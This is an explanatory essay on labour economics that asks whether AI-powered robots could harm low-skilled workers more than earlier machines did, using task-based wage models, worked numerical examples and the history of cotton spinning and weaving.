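# Why robots with AI might affect low-skilled workers differently from earlier automation

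## What it means for a machine to complement or replace a worker

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines or software. For two centuries, people have repeatedly warned that it would wipe out jobs, and so far they have been wrong about the total number of jobs. Autor (2015) points out in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the share of Americans in paid work rose over the twentieth century. Robots that run on artificial intelligence (AI) have revived the worry, and this time it comes with a specific reason to think the past is a poor guide.

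A power drill complements a carpenter because it lets them bore more holes in a day but still needs someone to operate it. A robot that could fetch, measure, drill and stack the timber would replace the carpenter. One argument is that most earlier machines were like the drill. They increased what a manual worker produced and left that worker with something to do, so employers who bought more machines also wanted more workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates this with hammers: plentiful hammers make hands more valuable, but hammers lose value when there are too few hands to swing them. Trammell expects advanced robotics and AI to break that link. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) summarises a similar view held by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that many earlier technologies still left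 people clear roles, such as loading raw materials or operating the machine that had taken over the heavy work.

### Tasks, jobs and skill

A task is a single step of production, such as welding a seam or packing a box, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of a shirt, which requires many tasks, from design, spinning, weaving and dyeing to accounting, transport and selling. People or capital (machines and software) can do each task, and technology changes which of them does it.

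Machines usually take over tasks one at a time, so a job can survive the loss of several. A warehouse worker may unload lorries, read damaged labels, fill shelves and sweep up broken glass. A conveyor that unloads the lorries removes one task and leaves the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) notes that people with the same job title in different decades may do very different tasks.

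Economists call work low-skilled when it needs little formal education, even if it is hard to do. Cleaning a hotel room takes no diploma, but it requires good eyesight, a sure grip and constant small decisions about objects that are never in quite the same place. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) describes skill in the economist's sense as a worker's expertise in performing tasks, and schooling as only a rough measure of it.

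Some models define "unskilled" differently. *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2016) uses the term for workers for whom robots are very close substitutes, whatever their education, and assumes that they make up about half the labour force. The result that robots lower unskilled workers' pay therefore follows almost by definition. It remains an open question whether the workers robots can replace are in fact those with little schooling.

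### One machine, two groups of workers

A machine complements a group of workers if its wider use raises demand for them, and substitutes for them if its wider use lowers that demand. The same machine can complement one group while substituting for another.

On a building site, one excavator driver can dig in a morning what would take a gang of people days with shovels. The excavator replaces the diggers and complements the driver, whose skill is of no use without it. It also complements the people who lay pipe in the trenches, because trenches are now cheaper to dig and there are more of them to fill. Autor writes that a worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall.

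When a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job, the tasks it cannot do usually become more valuable, because most production needs every step to go right. A fast pipe-layer spends much of the day waiting if digging is slow and unreliable, but once digging is quick, the pipe-layer's speed determines how much the whole crew finishes. Wages may not rise, though. If thousands of people can learn to lay pipe in a week, newcomers will enter the work and hold pay down. This is especially relevant to low-skilled work, which is largely defined by how little training it requires.

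The word "productive" can mislead because it can refer to average or marginal output. In *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, a 2015 Equitable Growth post, the economist Brad DeLong objected that an earlier version of Autor's building-site example showed only a rise in average output per worker. DeLong argued that the relevant measure is the marginal product, the amount that one more worker would add. Employers hire on that basis, and the two measures can move in opposite directions.

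Suppose an orchard holds 2,500 crates of fruit, and ten pickers gather 100 crates each before the season ends. An eleventh picker would add another 100. Then the grower buys a machine that gathers 2,400 crates, leaving the ten pickers to share the last 100. Output per picker rises from 100 crates to 250, but an eleventh picker would now add nothing, and the grower could dismiss nine of the ten without reducing the harvest. The machine is therefore a substitute, both by DeLong's test and by the definition used here.

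### Why higher output per worker can mean fewer jobs

A tool can reduce the number of workers even if it doesn't take over anyone's whole job. Suppose ten people in a packing shed each pack 100 boxes a day, 1,000 in all, and new equipment lets each of them pack 200. If the shed still sells 1,000 boxes, it needs only five people. If sales grow to 1,600, it needs eight. At 2,000, all ten keep their jobs, and at 3,000, the shed has to hire five more. Because output per worker has doubled, employment rises only if sales more than double.

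*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) expresses this as a formula, L = D(p)/A, where L is employment, A is output per worker and D(p) is the quantity that customers buy at price p. In a competitive market the price follows the labour cost of each unit, so p = w/A, where w is the wage, and doubling A halves the price. The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The elasticity for cotton cloth was well above 1 in the nineteenth century, when output per worker rose almost thirtyfold and people bought a hundred times as much cloth.

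Self-service supermarket checkouts probably replace workers. In an example from Tawil, four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Output per worker quadruples, but the shop would have to sell four times as many groceries to need all four workers at the checkouts, and its customers won't buy that much more food.

Bessen's formula describes labour-augmenting technology, which makes workers more productive in tasks they keep doing. Bessen found that machines rarely replace people completely and set those cases aside, but the argument about AI robots concerns those cases. If a robot does all the packing, the shed employs no packers whether it sells 1,000 boxes or 10,000. Extra sales can still create other work, such as driving lorries or mending conveyors, but only while people do those tasks.

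### Measuring who gains

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. A factory that buys cloth for $400 and sells the finished shirts for $1,400 has added $1,000 of value. If it pays $600 in wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. Suppose automatic sewing then raises value added to $1,500 and the wage bill to $750. The labour share has fallen to 50 per cent, although the workers together earn more than before. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence of falling pay. According to Trammell, owners of capital in rich countries as a whole have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income, which leaves 60 to 80 per cent for workers.

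The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. If every motorised cart in a warehouse needs a porter to steer it, cheaper carts will hardly change the number of carts per porter, and the elasticity is near zero. If the carts steer themselves, the elasticity is high. At an elasticity of 1, a change in the relative price leaves the ratio of spending on carts to spending on porters unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of carts raises the number of carts per porter by about 5 per cent, so spending on carts falls relative to spending on porters. With an elasticity of 2, the number of carts per porter rises by more than 20 per cent, so relative spending on carts rises.

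Most past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are low. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But these estimates average over all kinds of workers and machines, and they describe an economy without general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks in ordinary workplaces. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI capital and a combination of skilled workers and equipment, which makes them complements. This estimate has limited relevance to robots and low-skilled workers, because the AI capital consists of computer chips and the estimated version of the model pairs it only with skilled labour. For low-skilled workers, they cite a study of the American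 shale boom, during which manufacturers replaced low-skilled labour with capital.

When the elasticity is above 1, workers' share of income falls as capital accumulates, but wages need not fall. *Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu, 2025) explains that in standard models more capital still raises wages, provided that labour markets are competitive and the extra capital does not change which technologies firms develop and use. This result can fail for robots, which may act more like extra workers than extra equipment. In Berg and colleagues' model, robots in effect add to the supply of labour. People and robots compete to work with the same buildings and conventional machinery, so the wage drops as it would if many new workers had arrived.

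### Three questions that are easy to confuse

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission to study automation. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and it also recommended a guaranteed minimum income and public employment for people who could find no other job. These positions are consistent because a country can have plenty of work while particular people in it have none. Much of the disagreement over robots comes from applying a conclusion about one group of people to another.

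A displaced worker who has dug trenches for thirty years gains little from a vacancy for an excavator driver in another state. The Congressional Research Service warns that the people who lose the old jobs are not necessarily those who get the new ones, and that losing a job can reduce income for years and damage health. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, also thinks that automation may avoid mass unemployment but still force workers into new industries that demand new skills.

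Low-skilled workers as a group may do well even if the worker who digs foundations does not, for instance if cheaper foundations lead to more building and builders hire more labourers. The group may also do badly without anyone being fired. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), much of the adjustment to industrial robots came through fewer young people entering manufacturing. A study that followed only the existing workforce would miss most of that loss.

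Average wages can rise while low-skilled pay falls. When Berg and colleagues divided the workforce in their model into skilled and unskilled workers, cheaper robots raised output per person and skilled wages but cut unskilled wages in absolute terms. The average can also rise because the lowest-paid people have stopped working and are no longer counted.

### What the argument depends on

The case that AI robots will replace low-skilled workers, where earlier machines helped them, needs four claims to hold.

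1. Earlier technology mostly complemented low-skilled workers. Without this, AI robots might still do harm, but the harm would be of a familiar kind. The record is less friendly than the drill example suggests: the Congressional Research Service states that past innovations tended to replace work done by people with low or middle levels of education. Bessen's finding that machines seldom replace people completely is compatible with that, since a machine can take most of a labourer's tasks, and many labourers' jobs, while a few people stay on to run it.

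2. Robots with AI can do most manual tasks. GAO's *On the Horizon*, a 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, describes robots that have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms whose layout they did not know in advance. It also describes force and pressure sensors that remain expensive or largely ineffective for work that needs great strength or a gentle touch. A great deal hangs on the word "most". If a robot does nine tasks in ten and a person has to do the tenth, that person may be in the position of the excavator driver.

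3. The robots will be cheap enough. A robot that costs $30 an hour is no threat to a cleaner who earns $20, however well it cleans. One that does the same work for $5 is another matter, because no employer would then pay a person much more than $5 for it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) contains the general version of this point: where workers and AI are perfect substitutes, the wage equals the price of the AI, while workers who complement the technology earn more as it improves.

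4. Displaced workers will have nowhere to go. In the past, the Congressional Research Service notes, more education generally led to work that machines could not do, and AI now performs some tasks that used to require years of study. But office work was never the only way out. As people grow richer they also spend more on restaurant meals, cleaning and haircuts, and Autor counts on that spending to support employment in trades that technology has barely touched. Much of this is manual work, so whether it can still absorb displaced workers depends on how much of it the robots learn to do.

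## How the task-based model predicts wages and employment

For decades economists explained the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers with a model that contained no tasks. Technology could do only one thing in it, which was to make a group of workers more productive in everything they did. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, write its prediction as

change in ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) × change in ln(H/L) + ((σ − 1)/σ) × change in ln(AH/AL)

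Here wH and wL are skilled and unskilled wages, H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, AH and AL are their productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. A well-known estimate of σ is about 1.4. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in the number of skilled workers per unskilled worker lowers the skilled wage relative to the unskilled wage by about 7 per cent, and a 10 per cent rise in the relative productivity of skilled workers raises it by about 3 per cent.

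In this model, better technology can widen the gap between skilled and unskilled wages, but it can't lower unskilled wages. If surgeons learn to operate twice as fast, the effect on a hospital porter is the same as if the hospital had twice as many surgeons. There are more patients to move, so an extra porter is worth more. Technology that makes porters more productive also raises their pay when σ is 1.4. Unskilled wages could fall only if technology got worse or if the number of unskilled workers grew relative to the number of skilled ones.

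In the United States, the real wages of low-skilled workers, especially men, fell anyway. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2011) lists this first among the facts that the model could not explain. The model also required implausibly fast progress. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the productivity of skilled workers would have had to grow by 11.3 per cent a year to produce the rise in the American graduate pay premium between 1963 and 1987. That alone would have raised total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at least 1.9 per cent a year, but it actually grew by 1.2 per cent.

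### Who or what does each task

The task-based model divides production into tasks and determines which workers or machines do each one. In *Tasks at Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) trace it to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira, in which an economy grows as machines replace workers in one product line after another. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used tasks to study inequality, arguing that computers took over routine tasks, those that people can write down as explicit rules. In Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model, low-, middle- and high-skilled workers are spread along a continuous range of tasks, and machines can take over one section of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo later added new tasks and allowed for any number of groups of workers.

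Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the output of a single task as a sum. With one kind of worker it reads

y = aℓ + bk

where y is the amount of the task that gets done, ℓ is the number of workers on it, k is the number of machines, and a and b are the output of each worker and each machine. With several groups of workers, each group has its own term.

The plus sign reflects a strong assumption that workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. If a welder does 10 seams an hour and a robot does 30, one robot replaces three welders and needs no welder beside it. Restrepo thinks this describes a welding robot well, as long as the task is narrow. Programming and repairing the robot are separate tasks, which people may still do. The assumption fits less well where customers want to deal with a person, or where the machine needs someone to tend it, as early spinning machines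 did.

Because the welder and the robot are perfect substitutes, the firm uses whichever is cheaper per seam. A seam costs w/a with a welder, where w is the hourly wage, and r/b with a robot, where r is the robot's hourly cost. If the welder earns $30 an hour and the robot costs $45, a seam costs $3 with the welder and $1.50 with the robot, so the firm uses the robot. For tasks that no machine can do, b is zero. Automation means that b rises from zero to a level high enough to make the machine cheaper.

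Tasks are harder to substitute for one another, since extra welding can't make up for missing paint. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is λ. When λ is 1, each task receives a fixed share of total spending, whatever its price.

A group's task share, written Γ, is the weight in production of the tasks it performs. When λ is 1, this is also the group's share of all income, so the wage is easy to find:

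w = Γ × Y/L

where Y is the economy's total output and L is now the number of workers in the group. A group's pay therefore depends on how much the economy produces, how much of the work belongs to the group, and how many people share that work.

### The two effects of automation

If the number of workers stays the same, the percentage change in a group's wage is, to a first approximation,

change in wage = change in output − share of its tasks lost

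For other values of λ, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the right-hand side by λ. The loss of tasks is the displacement effect. Demand falls for the workers whose tasks machines take over, because the same number of people must crowd into fewer tasks. The rise in output is the productivity effect. Automation lowers costs, so the economy produces more and demand for labour rises in all the remaining tasks.

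One more equation determines how much output rises. Competition forces firms to pass on cost savings, and the owners of machines earn only the going rate, so the whole gain goes to wages. The sum of every group's wage change, weighted by the group's share of total costs, must therefore equal the saving from automation as a share of total costs. This means average wages always rise in this model. That result depends on competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), and a supply of machines that can expand without their price going up.

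In an example economy, manual workers receive 20 per cent of costs, other workers 40 per cent and capital 40 per cent. The number of workers is fixed, firms can get any number of machines at a constant price, λ is 1, and nobody switches tasks. Machines then take over a tenth of manual tasks at about 74 per cent of what the workers cost, a log cost saving of 0.3.

The automated tasks made up 2 per cent of all costs, so the saving is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 per cent. Call the rise in output g per cent. Other workers have lost no tasks, so their wages also rise by g. Manual workers have lost a tenth of theirs, so their wages change by g − 10. The weighted wage changes must add up to the saving:

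0.4 × g + 0.2 × (g − 10) = 0.6

This gives g = 4.3. Output and other workers' wages rise by 4.3 per cent, while manual wages fall by 5.7 per cent. The average wage rises by 1 per cent. Output grows much more than the 0.6 per cent saving because firms add machines, whose share of costs rises from 40 to 42 per cent.

For manual wages to hold steady, output would have to rise by 10 per cent. Other workers' wages would then also rise by 10 per cent, adding an amount equal to 4 per cent of total costs to the wage bill. The saving on the automated 2 per cent of costs would have to offset this increase, so the log saving must be 2. The machine would therefore have to do the work for about 14 per cent of the labour cost, or about 40 cents for the welder's $3 seam.

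The required log saving is 2 whether machines take a tenth of manual tasks or a twentieth. It equals the total wages of other workers divided by the total wages of manual workers, here 40/20. If manual workers earned half of all wages instead of a third, a log saving of 1 would be enough, and the machine could cost 37 per cent as much as the workers it replaces. If they earned only a tenth, the log saving would have to be 9, which no real machine achieves. The smaller a group's share of wages, the larger the saving must be, because more of the gain from displacing its workers goes to everyone else.

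Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human agents even though customers generally consider it poor. Such technologies have the full displacement effect but hardly any productivity effect, so in their model they are worse for workers than much better machines that do the same tasks.

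Low-paid work is especially exposed to so-so automation because the saving depends on the wage as well as the machine. A robot that costs $12 an hour saves $28 an hour when it replaces an equally fast welder on $40, but only $1 when it replaces an equally fast dishwasher on $13. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that when wages are low and workers plentiful, automation brings modest gains and may reduce the total demand for labour.

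This also avoids the problem of implausibly fast progress, because automation can widen pay gaps greatly while adding little to productivity. In the example, manual wages fall by 10 per cent relative to other wages, while the cost saving is 0.6 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that automation could account for the whole rise in the graduate premium from 1963 to 1987 with productivity growth of only 0.54 per cent a year. This calculation uses their figure for industrial robots, a saving of 30 per cent on each automated task.

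The example has so far assumed that everyone keeps working, so only wages fall. Restrepo's model also allows for people working less when pay drops. If each 1 per cent cut in the wage reduces the amount of work people offer by 0.5 per cent, manual wages in the example fall by about 3.4 per cent and manual employment by about 1.7 per cent. With a binding minimum wage, wages would fall less and employment would fall more.

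### Why a low elasticity does not protect labour's share

When a firm automates tasks, displacement directly lowers its labour share. The automated tasks also become cheaper, which raises the labour share if λ is below 1 and lowers it further if λ is above 1.

Restrepo shows that the displacement effect dominates, so automation lowers the labour share, whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks (λ). Suppose a firm has costs of $100, of which $60 is wages, and machines take over tasks that cost it $6 in wages. In the case most favourable to labour, the machines are free and tasks can't replace one another at all, so the firm spends nothing extra on the automated ones. Its costs fall to $94 and its wages to $54, and the labour share drops from 60 per cent to 57.4 per cent. Real machines cost something, which makes the drop larger. If they do the automated tasks at a log saving of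 0.3 (about 26 per cent), the labour share falls to about 54.5 per cent when λ is 0.5, 54 per cent when it is 1, and 53.4 per cent when it is 1.5.

The low past estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are therefore weak evidence that robots won't reduce labour's share of income. They measure how firms respond when the price of labour or of existing machines changes, not what happens when a machine becomes able to do something that only people could do before. A robot that learns to pack boxes can cut the labour share of a warehouse even if the elasticity is well below 1.

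A firm's labour share can fall while its workforce grows. If the same firm automates a tenth of its labour tasks at a log saving of 0.3, with λ at 1 and the wage and rivals' prices unchanged, its costs fall by about 1.8 per cent. It then employs about 3 per cent fewer workers if a 1 per cent price cut raises the quantity it sells by 5 per cent, but about 3 per cent more if the same cut raises it by 8 per cent.

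Part of that growth comes at the expense of rivals, which lose customers and may lay off workers. Restrepo therefore warns that job gains at firms with robots are weak evidence of how workers as a whole fare. He also considers it a mistake to treat the elasticity of demand for a product as the main determinant of automation's total effect. Bessen's formula centres on that elasticity, which remains a good guide to employment in one industry. But the displaced workers' prospects depend on how much the whole economy gains and on what other tasks they can do.

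### Four kinds of technology

Besides automating tasks, technology can change production by making workers better at the tasks they already have, making machines better at the tasks they already do, or creating new tasks. The table applies the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues to the example economy at two values of λ. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) takes the lower value, 0.5, from an estimate of how firms substitute between groups of workers.

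| Change | Manual wages, λ = 1 | Other wages, λ = 1 | Manual wages, λ = 0.5 | Other wages, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers become 10% more productive in their existing tasks | +3.3% | +3.3% | −3.3% | +6.7% |
| Existing machines become 10% more productive in their existing tasks | +6.7% | +6.7% | +6.7% | +6.7% |
| Machines take over a tenth of manual tasks at a log saving of 0.3 | −5.7% | +4.3% | −12.4% | +7.6% |

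**Labour-augmenting technology.** A better drill lets builders bore more holes. If the rest of the building industry has little use for extra holes, their price falls by more than output per builder rises, and the builders earn less. Plumbers and electricians, who now get their holes more cheaply, earn more. This is why manual wages fall in the table when λ is 0.5, even though machines have taken no tasks and manual workers have become more productive. In this economy, manual wages fall when λ is below two-thirds and rise when it is above. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues object to calling a technology "augmenting" as though that guaranteed higher pay.

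The risk of falling demand for labour is greater for a narrow group than for workers as a whole. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that, in a model with a single kind of labour, labour-augmenting technology raises demand for labour if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 minus the labour share. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the elasticity must be above 0.4, and they think it is just below 1.

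**Capital-augmenting technology.** If a firm replaces a slow conveyor with a fast one, nobody loses a task, because a machine was already doing the work. All wages rise by the same proportion, whatever the value of λ. The same is true of a better robot if it only improves on what earlier robots did. This result no longer holds if machines become more productive at all tasks, because they then also become competitive in tasks at the edge of what people do.

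Automation lowers manual wages about twice as much when λ is 0.5, because the remaining tasks absorb the displaced workers less easily. A low λ also weakens the conclusion of Acemoglu and colleagues that a large enough cost saving always outweighs displacement. Their conclusion holds in the example when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5, even machines that did a tenth of manual tasks for nothing would leave manual wages about 7 per cent lower, because the economy would still have to pay for the tasks that go with the automated ones.

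**New tasks** are tasks that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines. Radiography created the radiologist's job, and smartphones with satellite navigation created new kinds of delivery job. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the result the reinstatement effect. It is the opposite of displacement, because workers can spread their hours over more tasks instead of crowding into fewer. New tasks always raise the labour share and the wages of the people who get them, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect them to raise most other wages too.

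In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers if unskilled workers can do them more cheaply, and widen it if skilled workers can. Deliveries ordered by phone created work for people because no machine could carry the parcel up the stairs, but a new warehouse task does not help low-skilled workers if a robot does it from the start.

### Ripple effects

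The worked example assumes that nobody switches tasks. In practice, a displaced packer looks for other work, perhaps in cleaning or a kitchen, and may get it by accepting lower pay. Cleaners then face more competition, and some move into other work. Economists call these knock-on changes ripple effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, had already described how automation aimed at one group of workers could change another group's wages.

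Acemoglu and colleagues collect these effects in a grid they call a propagation matrix. It has a row and a column for each group, and each entry shows how a change in demand for one group affects another group's wages. The entries include every round of switching, as packers compete with cleaners, cleaners compete with kitchen hands, and so on. Two groups that are good at the same tasks have large entries for each other.

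In the example, the average wage rises by 1 per cent whether or not workers can switch tasks, but switching spreads the manual workers' loss across other workers. If manual workers could do other workers' tasks almost equally well, a tiny pay cut would get them enough of those tasks, and everyone's wage would rise by the same 1 per cent. The manual workers would avoid their 5.7 per cent loss, and the other workers would give up most of their 4.3 per cent gain. Real economies lie somewhere between this case and one in which no one can switch.

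Automation therefore lowers a group's real wage only when it is concentrated on that group, the group can't easily take over tasks from others, and the cost saving is too small to make up for the loss. If machines took an equal share of every group's tasks, all wages would rise, because the average wage must rise and no group would do worse than average.

Ripple effects can also reach workers whose own tasks aren't automated. Suppose machine operators and cleaners are equally good at each other's work. If machines replace the operators and the operators' pay falls, the cleaners' pay falls too, even though no robot can clean. Acemoglu and colleagues use this to explain how automating middle-skilled work could reduce the pay of the lowest-paid workers. A researcher who compared the two groups' pay would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the machines had done no harm.

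More investment does not necessarily keep the displaced group's wages from falling. In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the productivity effect dominates in the long run, once the capital stock has adjusted and the interest rate has returned to its old level. The worked example already allows for that adjustment, since firms can get any number of machines at a constant price. The average wage in the example rises, as their result suggests, but manual wages still fall.

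### Middle tasks or everything below a threshold

The formulas give the effect of automating a particular set of tasks, but they don't predict which tasks machines will take over. To work this out, Acemoglu and Loebbing rank tasks from simplest to most complex and workers from least to most skilled, and assume that more skilled workers have an advantage in more complex tasks. In their model, machines can take over tasks in either of two patterns that matter for low-skilled workers.

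In what Acemoglu and Loebbing call interior automation, machines do tasks of intermediate complexity, and people do the simpler and more complex ones. In low-skill automation, machines do every task below some threshold of complexity, and people do the rest. Automation is interior if, in the simplest task, the least skilled worker's wage per unit of output is lower than the machine's cost per unit. Otherwise, machines do that task too, and the result is low-skill automation.

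People can keep the simplest tasks for two reasons, and both may apply at once. Machines may be bad at these tasks because they require dexterity and everyday knowledge that nobody can write down as rules, an explanation Autor has stressed. Workers may also be paid so little that a machine isn't worth buying. Better robots remove the first obstacle to automation, and cheaper robots or higher wages remove the second.

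As long as automation stays in the middle of the range of tasks, cheaper machines widen the band of automated tasks in both directions and push workers towards the tasks on either side. The nearer workers are to the band, the worse their wages do relative to everyone else's. Real wages fall for some of the workers closest to it when machines still do few tasks, because the productivity effect is then small. The lowest-paid workers are partly sheltered because they are further from the band. Acemoglu and Loebbing find that wages for all groups are more likely to rise when machines already do many tasks, since each further fall in machine prices then cuts costs across more of production.

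If machines keep improving, and if the least skilled workers have their greatest advantage over machines in complex rather than simple tasks, the band of automated tasks eventually extends to the simplest ones. All workers then move towards more complex tasks, and each worker's wage falls relative to those of more skilled workers. This reverses the earlier effect on relative wages at the lower end. The lowest-paid, who were partly sheltered before, now gain the least or lose the most, though their real wages need not fall because the productivity effect may be large by then.

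The task-based model makes the argument about AI robots more precise than the contrast between a drill and a robot that replaces the carpenter. Earlier machines could displace many people and still leave low-skilled workers with simple manual tasks that were hard for machines or that people did too cheaply to be worth automating. A robot that could do those tasks at low cost would shift more of the losses to low-skilled workers, even if it displaced no more people in total than earlier machines did.

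Acemoglu and Loebbing also revisit a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1950 called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and expected anyone who competed with it to suffer accordingly. In their model, this is true of workers whose strengths and weaknesses across all tasks closely match the machine's. Switching tasks doesn't help these workers, because the machine is also relatively good at whatever they do relatively well. But the average wage rises, so wages can't fall for everyone, and there may be no workers who match the machine this closely.

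Policies that raise low pay can lead firms to automate low-skilled work. When Acemoglu and Loebbing raise the American minimum wage in their model from $10.35 to about $16 an hour, wages at the bottom rise by up to 10 per cent, but total employment falls by about 10 per cent, with all of the loss among the lowest-skilled workers. A smaller supply of low-skilled workers also makes it more profitable to automate their tasks, but their real wages still rise because the direct effect of scarcity raises wages more than the loss of tasks lowers them.

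To project future effects, Acemoglu and Loebbing fit the model to American wages in 1980 and to the estimated effects of automation up to 2016. Over that period the price of equipment and software fell by 79 per cent. In the model, a second fall of the same size extends automation further towards the lowest-paid work and increases inequality by more than the first did. They then model AI as machines that get better at tasks people still do but improve little at tasks machines already perform. They set the overall economic gain from AI equal to that from the price fall. The lowest-paid workers do worse under AI than when equipment and software get cheaper, and the highest-paid do better.

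The AI in this exercise is mainly generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Acemoglu and Loebbing expect it to affect mostly mental work, but they stress that its reach is uncertain. The result for the lowest-paid assumes that machines improve at both ends of the range of tasks, so it shows what would happen if AI reached simple manual work but doesn't predict that it will. The model also places all work on a single scale of complexity, which is a serious simplification for robotics, where folding a towel can be harder for a machine than welding a car.

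## What earlier machines and computers did to low-skilled work

The idea that AI robots would affect low-skilled workers differently from earlier machines assumes that those machines mostly raised such workers' output and left them with plenty to do. We can test this assumption on cotton mills, farm machinery, telephone exchanges and computers by looking at which tasks the machines took over, which ones people kept, and what then happened to output, jobs and pay.

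### Spinners and weavers

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers cross the yarn on a loom. British inventors mechanised spinning first. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours on the spinning mule of 1780, and about 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of 1795.

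Some of these machines helped workers do more, as a drill helps a carpenter, while others replaced their skill. The spinning jenny was small enough to use at home, and a 1904 history quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson says it "simply multiplied human hands". The same history describes the water-frame, which was used in factories, as a substitute for human skill. Spinning machines replaced hand spinners, who rioted against them in 1779, but the protests soon stopped because cheap yarn created a great deal of work for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn and cost little to start. The number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, when they earned about 240 pence a week, twice the pay of a cotton factory worker.

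The power loom then took over weaving, as the mule had taken over spinning, and left factory workers to tend the machine. By 1820 a handloom weaver's weekly pay had fallen to 99 pence, and by 1830 to 75. Prices changed much less, so the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. Averaged across the four, it would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

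MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes this collapse to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. But there were probably too few power looms to explain all of it. Britain had only 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against 240,000 handloom weavers, and in the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Average pay across the cotton industry had already dropped from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Part of this early fall probably came from the growing number of weavers. Spinning machines had made weaving pay well, which drew newcomers into a trade that almost anyone could enter, and the number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820.

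The power loom explains what happened next much better. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and one could do up to seven and a half times the work of a handloom. At that rate they could have replaced 750,000 handloom weavers, three times as many as there were.

Few of the weavers found better work. Some refused factory work because they hated the discipline, but factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820. Spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry was booming in Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived. The weavers' numbers did not start to fall until the 1830s. Across the whole economy, real wages barely rose before the 1820s.

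In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his main work, and he wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do everything that workers did. The argument about AI robots is a version of this idea limited to manual work.

It is unclear whether the handloom weavers count as low-skilled. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe the textile machines as a deliberate attempt to automate the work of skilled artisans. Acemoglu and Johnson also call the weavers skilled, but add that the trade generally needed no great expertise. Either way, the people who took the new jobs needed less craft training. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. The looms made the boy far more productive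 without helping the weaver.

American workshops went through a similar change. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) cite an 1886 government report on gun-making. One worker with ordinary hand tools could turn and fit one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers using specialised machines and dividing the steps between them finished 125 to 150. In *‘Mechanization Takes Command’*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020) used a much larger government survey from the 1890s and found that factory methods cut the time needed for production tasks by 85 per cent.

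### Why the mills kept hiring

Employment in American cotton mills grew for about a century even as machines reduced the labour needed to make cloth. Bessen's figures for the nineteenth century imply that the labour needed per yard fell by about 97 per cent while the number of workers more than tripled. In the twentieth century the machines kept improving at a similar pace, but most of the mill jobs disappeared.

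Bessen explains the turn by how people used cloth. In the early nineteenth century a typical adult owned one set of clothes, so when the price of cloth fell, people had many uses for more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full wardrobes and used the extra cloth for curtains and upholstery. Bessen's model ranks the uses of a product by how much each is worth to the buyer. At a high price people pay only for the most valuable uses. Each price cut adds more uses, until few are left.

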